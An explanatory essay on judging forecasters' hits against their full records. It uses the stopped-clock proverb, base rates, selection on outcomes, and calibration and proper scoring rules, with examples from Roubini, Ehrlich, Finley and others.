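# "A stopped clock is right twice a day": how to judge a forecaster's hits

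## What the saying means and what a single hit can show

The English saying "A stopped clock is right twice a day" means that anyone can be right occasionally, if only by chance, according to Word Histories' page on its origin, *even a stopped clock is right twice a day*. A clock that has stopped at ten past six still shows the correct time twice every twenty-four hours. Speakers often use the saying more narrowly, about a person who holds one fixed belief whatever happens and so is bound to be correct now and then.

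Forecasters often hear that a stopped clock is right twice a day. In 2008, Nouriel Roubini, a New York University economist nicknamed "Dr. Doom", was winning praise for foreseeing the troubles of the American economy. Harvard Magazine's *Bearer of Bad News* (2008) reported that one critic had responded with the saying, meaning that Roubini's correct prediction was no proof of skill. Whether that is fair depends on what a forecaster said on all the other occasions, and a little arithmetic shows how much.

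### History of the saying

The earliest known version presents the stopped clock as an example to follow. In *The Spectator* of 28 July 1711, the essayist Joseph Addison pitied people living far from town who chased its fashions and never caught up. He advised them to keep permanently to one style of dress, because "the mode would some time or other overtake them", just as the right hour comes round to a stopped clock. He added that a man hunting all over town for someone who keeps moving would do better to wait at a street corner.

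Washington Irving, the American humorist, used the image to mock politicians in his *History of New York* (1809). He pretended to admire rulers who are "persevering and consistent in error", since a stopped clock is certain to be right twice a day while others keep running and are continually wrong. A New Jersey newspaper made the same joke in 1839 about clocks that run fast or slow, "like some people". The English banker and politician William Joseph Denison came closest to the modern use in 1841, when he told the outgoing Whig ministers to keep opposing public opinion every time, because then they would be right whenever the public was mistaken.

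The word "even" came later. O'Toole (2016), in *A clock that stands still is sure to point right once in twelve hours*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced a version beginning "Even a stopped clock" to 1880 and today's exact wording to 1892, though he had not yet verified the dates. Addison and Irving had offered the stopped clock, more or less in jest, as a model to copy. Adding "even" changed the tone, because the speaker now acknowledges someone's success but denies them credit for it.

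### Two clocks, and a man who reads the right time

Around 1850 the young Lewis Carroll, who later wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, turned the idea into a puzzle for *The Rectory Umbrella*, a magazine he made for his brothers and sisters. Collingwood prints it in full in *The Lewis Carroll Picture Book* (1899). Carroll asks which is better, a clock that is right once a year or a clock that is right twice a day, and the reader naturally picks the second. He then offers a choice between a clock that has stopped and one that loses a minute a day, and the reader picks the one that loses a minute. But that clock must lose twelve hours, or 720 minutes, before it is right again, which takes 720 days. It is therefore right only about once in two years, while the stopped clock is right twice a day, so the reader's second choice contradicts the first.

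The reader rightly objects that a clock's being right is no use if nobody can tell when, and with a stopped clock you need another clock to tell. Carroll jokes in reply that a stopped clock pointing to eight is right at eight o'clock, so the reader should keep watching it, and "the very moment it is right it will be eight o'clock".

Stepney, a computer scientist, gives the fullest answer in a blog post that treats a clock as a simple computer. Somebody sets it, it runs, and somebody reads off the result, correcting it if necessary. At a conference in Toulouse in 1999, her watch was stuck an hour behind, on British time, so she added an hour to get French time. A watch that loses a minute every hour needs a bigger correction, but one exists. No correction works for a stopped clock, because its hands stay where they are whatever the hour. That reason is more important than her conclusion that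 a stopped clock is never right, which is stricter than ordinary usage.

Measuring errors instead of counting successes makes the same point. Measured the short way round the dial, a clock's error is between zero and six hours. If nobody ever resets or corrects Carroll's two clocks, the stopped one and the losing one are each wrong by an average of three hours over a full two-year cycle. The losing clock is worth having only because its hands move with the time, so a person who knows how its error changes can work out the correct time from its reading.

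In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell describes a person who relies on a stopped clock. *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) retells the case with a specific time. You walk past a clock that shows 9:12 and believe that it is 9:12, which it is, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Russell wrote in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that in such a case "I have a true belief as to the time, but not knowledge."

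He was arguing against the view that any true belief counts as knowledge. Many philosophers since have also required good reasons, and Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that the story can easily be extended to cover their view. Suppose a repairer has just returned the clock and sworn that it was in perfect order. You now have a decent reason for your belief, but it is still true only by luck. A newspaper reader who trusts a celebrated pundit may be in the same position.

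Griffin also recalls an older example of Russell's, from 1912, that fits forecasters rather well. A man believes that the late prime minister's last name begins with B. He is right, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was in fact Campbell-Bannerman. Similarly, an economist who predicts a recession because of oil prices, and gets one because of bank failures, is right about the recession but wrong about its cause.

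### Hits, base rates and constant forecasts

A *hit* is a prediction that came true, counted regardless of the forecaster's other predictions. The *base rate* is how often a given kind of event happens. A *constant forecast*, like a stopped clock's reading, stays the same whatever the evidence.

*Nouriel Roubini in TNR*, a 2009 post on the blog Crossing Wall Street, quotes a passage from *The New Republic* in which Anirvan Banerji, an economist at the Economic Cycle Research Institute, complains about Roubini. Banerji observed that recessions since the war had come about five years apart on average, so someone who forecasts one every year will eventually be right. Suppose the chance of a recession is one in five each year and the years are independent of each other, which is only roughly true of real economies. Someone who knows nothing about economics but predicts a recession every year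 then has a 67% chance of at least one hit within five years and an 89% chance within ten.

Banerji's imaginary pundit makes a *fixed-horizon forecast*, which always puts the event the same distance ahead, such as "by the end of next year", said every year. Each of these predictions can fail, and most do, but there is always a new one with a later deadline. A *fixed-date forecast* names one calendar date and keeps to it. Somebody who says "there will be a recession in 2031" has a single chance of being right, 20% at the base rate, and the forecast fails for good if the year ends without one. Its success would therefore count for more, even if the person making it is as stubborn as the pundit.

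### How much one hit is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a hit should change our opinion of a forecaster. It is the probability of the evidence if the forecaster is skilled, divided by its probability if the forecaster is not. A ratio above 1 counts in favour of skill, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Multiplying the earlier odds that the forecaster is skilled by this ratio gives the updated odds.

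In an example with invented numbers, 20 out of 100 pundits are skilled. A skilled pundit warns before 80% of crashes and gives a false warning in 10% of quiet years. The other 80 pundits warn of a crash every year. A crash comes, and you learn that a certain pundit warned of it. How likely is it that this pundit is skilled?

Of the 20 skilled pundits, 16 gave a warning, as did all 80 of the others. The pundit is one of these 96, so the chance of skill is 16 in 96, or about 17%, slightly lower than the 20% before the crash. A skilled pundit had an 80% chance of this hit and an unskilled one a 100% chance, so the ratio is 0.8, and odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 1 to 5. More hits of this kind lower the chance of skill further, because a pundit who always warns never misses a crash and a skilled one sometimes does. After three crashes, all of them warned of, the chance of skill is 11%.

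If the 80 unskilled pundits instead warn at random, in 20% of years, only 16 of them will have warned before the crash, alongside the same 16 skilled ones. The same hit then raises the chance that a pundit is skilled from 20% to 50%. The ratio has gone from 0.8 to 4, although the pundit did nothing different. If half of the unskilled pundits warn every year and half warn at random, the chance is 25%, only slightly higher than the 20% before the crash.

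The same sums work for the other things that can happen in a year:

| What happened | Chance of skill if the rest warn every year | Chance of skill if the rest warn at random in 20% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a crash | 17% | 50% |
| No warning, then a crash | 100% | 6% |
| Warning, then a quiet year | 2% | 11% |
| No warning, then a quiet year | 100% | 22% |

One quiet year without a warning is enough to rule out a constant forecaster, who warns every year. The same silence is almost no evidence against random guessing, since most random guessers were silent too, so the useful evidence there is the hit. Which evidence to look for therefore depends on which kind of bad forecaster you suspect. For a famous pessimist, it is the record in quiet years, which people leave out if they judge pundits only after a crash.

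The second row looks absurd because it implies that a pundit who misses a crash is certainly skilled. This follows from allowing only two kinds of pundit and assuming that only the skilled ones are ever silent. The certainty disappears if we include a few pundits who never warn of anything. In real cases too, a likelihood ratio is only as reliable as our assumptions about what unskilled forecasters do.

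### What the saying does not show

All of this concerns how far to trust the forecaster, not whether a particular forecast is true. A pundit who warns of a crash every year also warns in the year it happens, and dismissing that warning with the proverb would be a costly mistake.

Unlike a clock, a pundit also usually has reasons for a forecast. *The Man Who Saw It Coming*, an ABC News profile (Gomstyn, 2008), reports that Roubini told economists at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 that a housing slump would set off a severe recession. He predicted the fall of the subprime lenders, who made home loans to risky borrowers, and danger to the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the banks and finally the world economy. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff was unimpressed by the headline forecast because "he's called the recession repeatedly for many years", but he saw real value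 in how Roubini worked out dark scenarios and how they could happen. Roubini rejected the label "permabear", slang for an economist who always projects a downturn.

Both of Rogoff's remarks can be true. The forecast "a recession is coming" will come true about one year in five, whoever makes it. A recession that starts in housing and spreads through subprime lenders to the mortgage giants is much harder to predict by accident, so that part of the forecast deserves more credit. But the details also have to count when they are wrong. In the passage that Crossing Wall Street quotes, *The New Republic* noted that in 2004 Roubini had expected the coming recession to crash the dollar, which the crisis mostly strengthened. In September 2005, days after Hurricane Katrina, he had called economic disaster imminent, more than two years too early.

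Whatever one makes of that record, Roubini's argument about housing needed an answer in 2006, and "he always says that" didn't address it. NYU Stern's *Prof. Nouriel Roubini predicts a global economic downturn* reproduces a press comment that responds sensibly to another of his downturn forecasts. The writer expects some people to mutter about a stopped clock, but considers the argument and agrees that low interest rates and huge deficits had left governments with little means to cushion a slump.

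Repeating a forecast is not a fault in itself, because an unchanging forecast is correct when the risk is steady. Suppose somebody puts the risk of a crash at 10% every year, and five years pass without one. If the yearly risk really is 10% and the years are independent, the chance of five quiet years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the record is consistent with the forecast. If the stated risk were 90%, the chance would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the same record would be strong evidence against the forecast.

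The quiet years do not prove the modest forecaster right, either. Five years without a crash would have a 77% chance if the true annual risk were 5%, and a 33% chance if it were 20%, so they barely separate these figures. But the modest forecaster at least gave a figure that can be tested, whereas a pundit who says only that "a crash is coming" can claim to have meant 90% if the crash arrives and 10% if it does not.

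## Why dramatic events flatter forecasters who never change their mind

After a crash, people look for whoever warned of it, but hardly anyone rereads the previous year's forecasts after an uneventful year. A journalist on WBAA (2012), an American public radio station, recalled that after 2008 it became popular to "scour the past for apocalyptic predictions" that had come true.

*Selection on the outcome* means judging forecasters only on cases where a striking event happened. It favours people who always predict striking events, and it can make the best possible forecaster look worse than one who is wrong on purpose.

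### A simulation with a deliberately bad forecaster

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome could represent the severity of a year's economic troubles, with 0 for a typical year. Each is the sum of two random numbers that follow the bell curve, one that a good forecaster could know in advance and one that nobody could. The unforeseeable part accounts for two thirds of the variance, a standard measure of spread. About two thirds of the outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and 5% exceed 1.64.

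The perfect forecaster knows the foreseeable part and states it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and says 0 every time. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The fourth forecaster, in the last row of the table, says 2 every time and is not in the original simulation.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
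|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The foreseeable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | The foreseeable part plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |
| Constant alarmist | Always 2 | 2.02 | 0.28 |

Over all cases, the extremist's average error is about four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist does better on the largest 5% of outcomes. This is because extreme outcomes usually depend heavily on the part nobody could foresee. When the outcome is 2, the foreseeable part averages only a third of that, or 0.67. The perfect forecaster is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist, at 3.17, is 1.17 too high. Nobody checks the forecasts when the outcome is 0, although the perfect forecaster is then right on average and the extremist is 2.5 too high.

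The extremist's forecasts rise and fall with the evidence, so it is more like Stepney's watch in Toulouse than a stopped clock. The watch ran normally but showed the wrong hour. Anyone with the full record could make the extremist's forecasts perfect by subtracting 2.5 from each. The constant alarmist is a stopped clock, and it beats everyone on the extreme cases even though its forecasts contain no information about any particular year.

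How much this matters depends on how predictable the events are. Lerch and colleagues found that when enough of the outcome is foreseeable, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme cases too. For example, someone who added two metres to every entry in a tide table would be about two metres off even on the day of the year's highest tide, because the table was already nearly right. Recessions and crashes are much harder to predict than tides, so the problem matters more for them.

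### Grouping cases by the forecast

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. In his example, a supermarket predicts daily sales for thousands of items and correctly expects one of them to sell half a unit a day on average, or one every two days. On a day when that item sells none, its forecast was too high, and so were the forecasts for all the other unsold items, since sales forecasts are never negative. A manager who looks only at unsold items will conclude that the forecasts are too high, and one who looks only at best-sellers will usually conclude that they are too low. The manager should instead take all the items with a forecast of about half a unit and check whether they sold half a unit on average.

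In the simulation, this check shows the extremist's error because outcomes average 1 when the extremist predicts 3.5, just as they do when the perfect forecaster predicts 1. Applying the check to a pundit means collecting all the years in which they put the chance of a crisis at 10% and seeing whether a crisis came in about one in ten of them.

Some people, such as insurers and flood agencies, have good reason to care mostly about extremes. But giving extreme cases more weight in an ordinary score brings the bias back. Lerch and colleagues describe weighted scoring rules that avoid the problem. These rules take account of the probability a forecaster gave to an extreme outcome in every case, including the quiet ones, so false alarms worsen the score. Under one such rule, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The rule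 easily exposes the extremist, but the first two scores are so close that it would take a great many cases to tell real skill at predicting extremes from knowledge of the long-run average.

### When a bold hit is a bad sign

The extremist is an artificial character, but Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that real people who correctly predict extreme events also tend to be poor forecasters. According to NYU Stern's summary of the work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, the reason is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals often do.

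An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose outcomes again average 0 with the same spread as before, and two forecasters see the same clue, which is the outcome plus a random error that varies as much as the outcome does. The careful forecaster predicts half the clue's value, because half of its variance is error. The hasty one predicts its full value. In a year when the outcome is 2.5, the hasty forecaster has a 69% chance of having predicted more than 2, and the careful one has only a 7% chance. Yet over all years the hasty forecaster's average squared error is twice the careful one's. Such a hit is therefore strong evidence against skill, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 for the careful forecaster over the hasty one.

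Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. Denrell (2013) said in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the people in these experiments whose wild predictions succeeded were on average the worst predictors.

They also examined *The Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly survey of about 50 economists. According to a *Boston Globe* account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), the forecasts ran from July 2002 to July 2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest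 to the actual outcome in the last period. He was one of the few to foresee high inflation, and credited a visit to a Californian jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A contributor to the investing blog Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang used only three years of old data, and that their measure of success almost guarantees the result, since people who stray far from the average forecast will usually have large errors. The second complaint is partly right, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's own point that the traits that produce bold hits also produce misses.

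The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Three years of half-yearly surveys give about seven rounds of forecasts, and all the economists faced the same surprises, so a few unusual months could have decided the ranking. The correlation between extreme hits and average error was 0.53, which allows for many exceptions. Denrell's 2013 remark that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" goes further than this survey can support.

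### Lucky winners among many guessers

If enough people are guessing, selection can also make a celebrity out of someone with no leaning towards doom. A person who guesses ten yes-or-no outcomes by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If 1,000 people do this, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is 62%. With 10,000 people, it is over 99.9%.

The journalist Dan Gardner recalls Paul the Octopus, who picked eight results at the 2010 football World Cup and got them all right. Someone tossing a coin would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing the same, which is not very small considering how many people and animals were guessing that summer.

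A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people are skilled and are right 80% of the time on each outcome, while the other 990 toss coins. On average, 1.07 skilled people and 0.97 coin-tossers will get all ten right, so somebody with a perfect record has about a 53% chance of being skilled, up from 1%. If only 1 of the 1,000 were skilled, the chance would be about 10%. A newspaper reader usually sees the winner without knowing how many others took part or how many had any skill. The simplest way to find out more is to wait for the winner's next ten forecasts. On average, a coin-tosser will get five right and a skilled person eight.

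Meanwhile, the winner may already be collecting rewards. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which success brings further success, so small early differences due to chance can grow very large. The top performers may then have less merit, on average, than those just below them.

### Perennial doom and boom

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts of political events from some 300 experts. According to the *Boston Globe*'s summary of more than 80,000 predictions, quoted in Ritholtz (2011), *Inside the Paradox of Predictions*, the experts did about as well as chance, and those most in demand were bolder and less accurate. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability on average, but 12% of them happened. Optimists were almost as inaccurate, giving a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time.

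According to an article that the economist John Cochrane (2014) quotes, the experts in Tetlock's study who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also expected Hungary and Romania to slide into civil war. Anyone who judged them on Yugoslavia alone would have missed these errors and thought them brilliant.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, but not hundreds of millions. Because Ehrlich had given a date, his forecast could be tested, and it failed. Later editions changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". In 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's worst flaw was perhaps that it had been too optimistic.

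Ehrlich's best-known opponent was the economist Julian Simon, who was as consistently optimistic as Ehrlich was pessimistic. In 1980 Ehrlich bet Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years, and Simon won. His win is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because economists who later checked the other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon was right about food supplies, but he also counted cleaner air and water as support for his theories, though they were partly the result of regulations that Ehrlich and others had campaigned for.

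A constant optimist about the economy is right far more often than a constant pessimist. If a recession comes one year in five, someone who predicts growth every year is right 80% of the time and may look very wise at the end of a long boom. Gardner cites Charles Payne of Wall Street Strategies, who in December 2007 confidently expected a fabulous second half of 2008, but the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

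Roubini's record after 2008 is mixed. At Davos in January 2009, according to a *Telegraph* article quoted on Crossing Wall Street, he expected the advanced economies to stay in recession through all of 2009 and 2010, even if governments did everything right. The American recession ended in June 2009. He still expected an American debt crisis, but RealClearMarkets' *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (2010) observed that he was "smart and serious enough not to name a date" for it, and a forecast without a date can never clearly fail.

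But he did change his mind. Fortune (2014) reported that he was upbeat about the American economy at a conference in Las Vegas, where he compared himself with the gloomier Peter Schiff and said "you should call me Dr. Boom". In August 2024, he dismissed investors' fears of a downturn and joked that markets had predicted ten of the last three recessions (Fortune, 2024). No American recession began that year, so people who ignored him as a permabear would have missed a correct reassurance.

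The bank analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for her 2007 warning about Citigroup. In December 2010 she predicted that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, with dozens of large defaults in the next year. Nothing on that scale happened. The commentator Henry Blodget, quoted by FT Alphaville, argued that her warning had at least made the country aware of its towns' and states' budget shortfalls. That is a fair reason to be glad she spoke up, but it doesn't make her figure accurate. Roubini and Whitney are only two cases, both famous, so their later misses prove little about everyone who foresaw the crisis.

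### A forecaster who changed his mind

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, is an example of a forecaster whose warning depends on evidence. In January 2026 he said that the American stock market was not yet in an AI bubble. In November he put the chance that it was in one at 70%, according to *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Lamont watches for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, inflows of new money, and companies issuing new shares. In January he saw all of them except the last. Companies were buying back their shares, and he regards their executives as the "smart money", who sell when prices are too high. By his count, companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the 12 months to 12 November. About $2.2 trillion of that came from the rocket company SpaceX, whose flotation he counted at its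 full market value. Lamont admitted that one company does not make a wave, but without SpaceX companies still issued a net $192 billion, compared with net buybacks of $69 billion a year earlier. Among the things he said would make him sure are a successful flotation of the AI company Anthropic and a wave of smaller flotations.

Changing one's mind does not prove skill, since a coin-tosser's forecasts change too. Lamont's change means more because he had said in January which sign was missing, and he changed his forecast when it appeared. But his 70% will be hard to score because economists disagree about how to tell whether a market was in a bubble, even afterwards.

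### The cost of missing a disaster

A defender of perennial pessimists can reply that a missed disaster does far more harm than a false alarm, so it is better to warn too often. Forecasters may also be held responsible for their misses. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

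The difference in costs justifies acting on a low probability, but not overstating it. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on protection that would prevent a $100 million loss. Protection is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% can say so and give the town ample reason to act. Saying 70% adds nothing for this town, but it misleads a second town, where protection costs $50 million, into spending that money to avoid an expected loss of only $5 million. And if the forecaster says 70% for both a 5% risk and a 60% risk, nobody can tell which to deal with first.

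Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, raises a harder version of the objection. He argues that no record is long enough to check anyone's probabilities for the rarest and largest disasters, so he would rather guard against the worst and accept many false alarms. He is right that we learn almost nothing about a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year from twenty years without a disaster. But no government can afford to guard against every conceivable disaster. If it has money for a flood barrier or a stockpile of vaccines but not both, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely floods and epidemics are.

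## How calibration and scoring rules separate skill from luck

Checking a forecaster's whole record, including the quiet years, avoids judging them only on disasters, but it still requires a way to add up the results. The obvious method, counting correct calls, works badly when the event is rare.

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 American districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives his combined results:

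| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his figures, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecast of "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

But Finley did know something about tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, compared with a base rate of 1.8%. The true figure may be higher because, as he warned, his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts fully. The percentage of correct calls hides this skill because nearly all the correct calls were easy "no tornado" forecasts.

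Gilbert proposed leaving out the cases where Finley correctly forecast no tornado. That leaves 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both, and 28 of these were hits. Issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would have produced about 1.8 hits on average. Subtracting these lucky hits from both numbers gives Finley 26.2 out of 121.2, or 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 55%, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he gave a false alarm, 2.6%, for a score of 0.52. On both measures, perfect forecasts score 1 and anyone who always gives the same answer scores 0. Finley scores much higher on Peirce's measure because his 72 false alarms, though they outnumber his hits, are a tiny share of the 2,752 tornado-free cases.

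### Scoring probabilities

Finley's forecasts did not include how confident he was. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for forecasts that state a probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* explains that forecasters were tempted to say something other than what they expected because it would score better. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

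The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If you say 70%, you score 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles the score.

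A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. Suppose you believe that the chance of a crash is p, but you say q. Your expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If you believe an event has probability p and forecast q, your expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Your forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p, so you get the best expected score by reporting what you believe. This depends on squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. If the score were the unsquared gap, someone who believed 70% would expect 0.42 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%, and would do best to exaggerate.

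The *logarithmic score*, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. The two rules differ most on near-certain forecasts that fail. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Anyone who gave it 0% scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for that.

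MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives another reason to prefer the logarithmic score when there are more than two possible outcomes. Before an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, one person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing. Another says 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The Brier score favours the first forecast because it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the two results that did not happen. The logarithmic score favours the second because it counts only the probability given to the actual result. The two scores cannot disagree in this way on a single yes-or-no question.

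### Four forecasters over twenty years

Suppose a stock market crashes in 4 years out of 20. An alarmist puts the chance of a crash at 90% every year. He scores 0.01 in each crash year and 0.81 in each quiet one, for an average of 0.65. An optimist says 2% every year and averages 0.192. A third person always states the base rate, 20%, and averages 0.16. A selective forecaster says 60% in six years, including all four crash years, and 5% in the other fourteen, and averages 0.070.

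The Brier score is the sum of two parts. To find them, we group the years by the probability the forecaster gave, as Tichy recommended for the supermarket. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. One part of the score, the calibration error, is the squared gap between the two in each group, averaged over all the years. The alarmist gave a 90% chance of a crash every year, so there is only one group. Crashes came in 20% of those years, so the error is 0.7², or 0.49.

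*Refinement* is how well the different probabilities separate crash years from quiet ones. If crashes came in a fraction f of a group's years, the group's term is f(1 − f), again weighted by its share of all the years, and a lower total means better separation. A constant forecast puts all 20 years in one group, so its refinement term is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, whatever probability is repeated. The selective forecaster's fourteen 5% years contain no crashes and add nothing. The six 60% years contain four crashes, so their term is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. They make up 30% of the years, which brings the total to 0.067.

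The *skill score* is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a simple baseline. With the base rate as the baseline, it is 1 − (the forecaster's Brier score / 0.16), where 0.16 is the baseline's Brier score.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement term | Skill score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.650 | 0.490 | 0.160 | −3.06 | −1.86 |
| Always 2% | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.160 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
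| Always 20% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 60% in six years, 5% in the rest | 0.070 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.56 | −0.23 |

The skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against someone who always says 50%, the optimist would have a skill score of 0.23 and the base-rate forecaster 0.36, though neither distinguishes crash years from other years. The base rate is a tougher baseline, but slightly too tough here, because nobody knew in advance that exactly 4 of the 20 years would bring a crash. Brier noted that in practice a forecaster has to estimate the frequency from earlier records. Someone who had estimated 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.17.

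### Why good calibration is not enough

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell us whether next year is more dangerous than last year. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

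A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a partly random procedure guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

Calibration errors are fairly easy to repair. Whenever a forecaster says 70%, we can replace that number with how often it rained on the earlier days when they said 70%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error. For example, someone who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has a calibration error of 0.0625 but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so their corrected forecasts approach 100% and 0%.

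This is how Stepney got French time from a watch stuck on British time. The same correction would turn the alarmist's 90% into about 20%, which is a great improvement, but the refinement term of 0.16 would remain because the alarmist's forecast, like a stopped clock's reading, never changes.

In *Proper Calibeating* (2025), Foster and Hart show that every proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement in this way. But which of two well-calibrated forecasters sorts the cases better can depend on the proper rule used, so a narrow lead under one rule is weak evidence. The selective forecaster's lead is large and holds under both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

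### How many forecasts it takes

Someone who picked six of the 20 years at random would have a 1 in 323 chance of including all four crashes. The selective forecaster's record is therefore good evidence of skill, unless you picked this forecaster out of 1,000 pundits after seeing their results, since about three of them would be expected to get all four by guessing.

Most real forecasters have a much smaller advantage, which takes more questions to detect. Suppose someone is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions on which a coin-tosser would be right on half. A test that this forecaster has an 80% chance of passing, and a coin-tosser only a 5% chance, needs about 150 questions. For someone who is right 80% of the time, fewer than 20 are enough, but for someone right 55% of the time, it takes more than 600.

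These figures assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about whether five neighbouring countries will enter a recession are closer to one question asked five times. If 150 questions come in 30 groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they give only about as much information as 50 independent questions. A pundit who correctly predicts a banking crisis and then counts each bank's fall as a separate success has made one or perhaps two good forecasts.

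Luck can still decide who scores better when forecasters are scored on their probabilities. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on events that are really 50–50. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is above 0.02, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

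### Easy questions

A forecaster can also get a good score by choosing easy questions. Suppose somebody gives ten events a 90% chance and none of them happens. Their Brier score is 0.81, which is terrible. If they then add 100 correct forecasts at 99% on questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, their score falls to 0.074. This is about as good as the selective forecaster's 0.070, although they have done no better on the difficult questions.

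Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* makes the point with an oracle of Delphi that advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even someone who knew the true probabilities could expect a score that good only if the events were mostly near-certain one way or the other, with chances of around 9% or 91%. The article considers a test that compares the oracle's actual score with the score it should expect if its own probabilities were correct. In the crash example, the alarmist should expect 0.09 but scores 0.65, which shows extreme overconfidence. However, anyone can pass this test by always saying 50%, because their expected and actual scores will both be 0.25.

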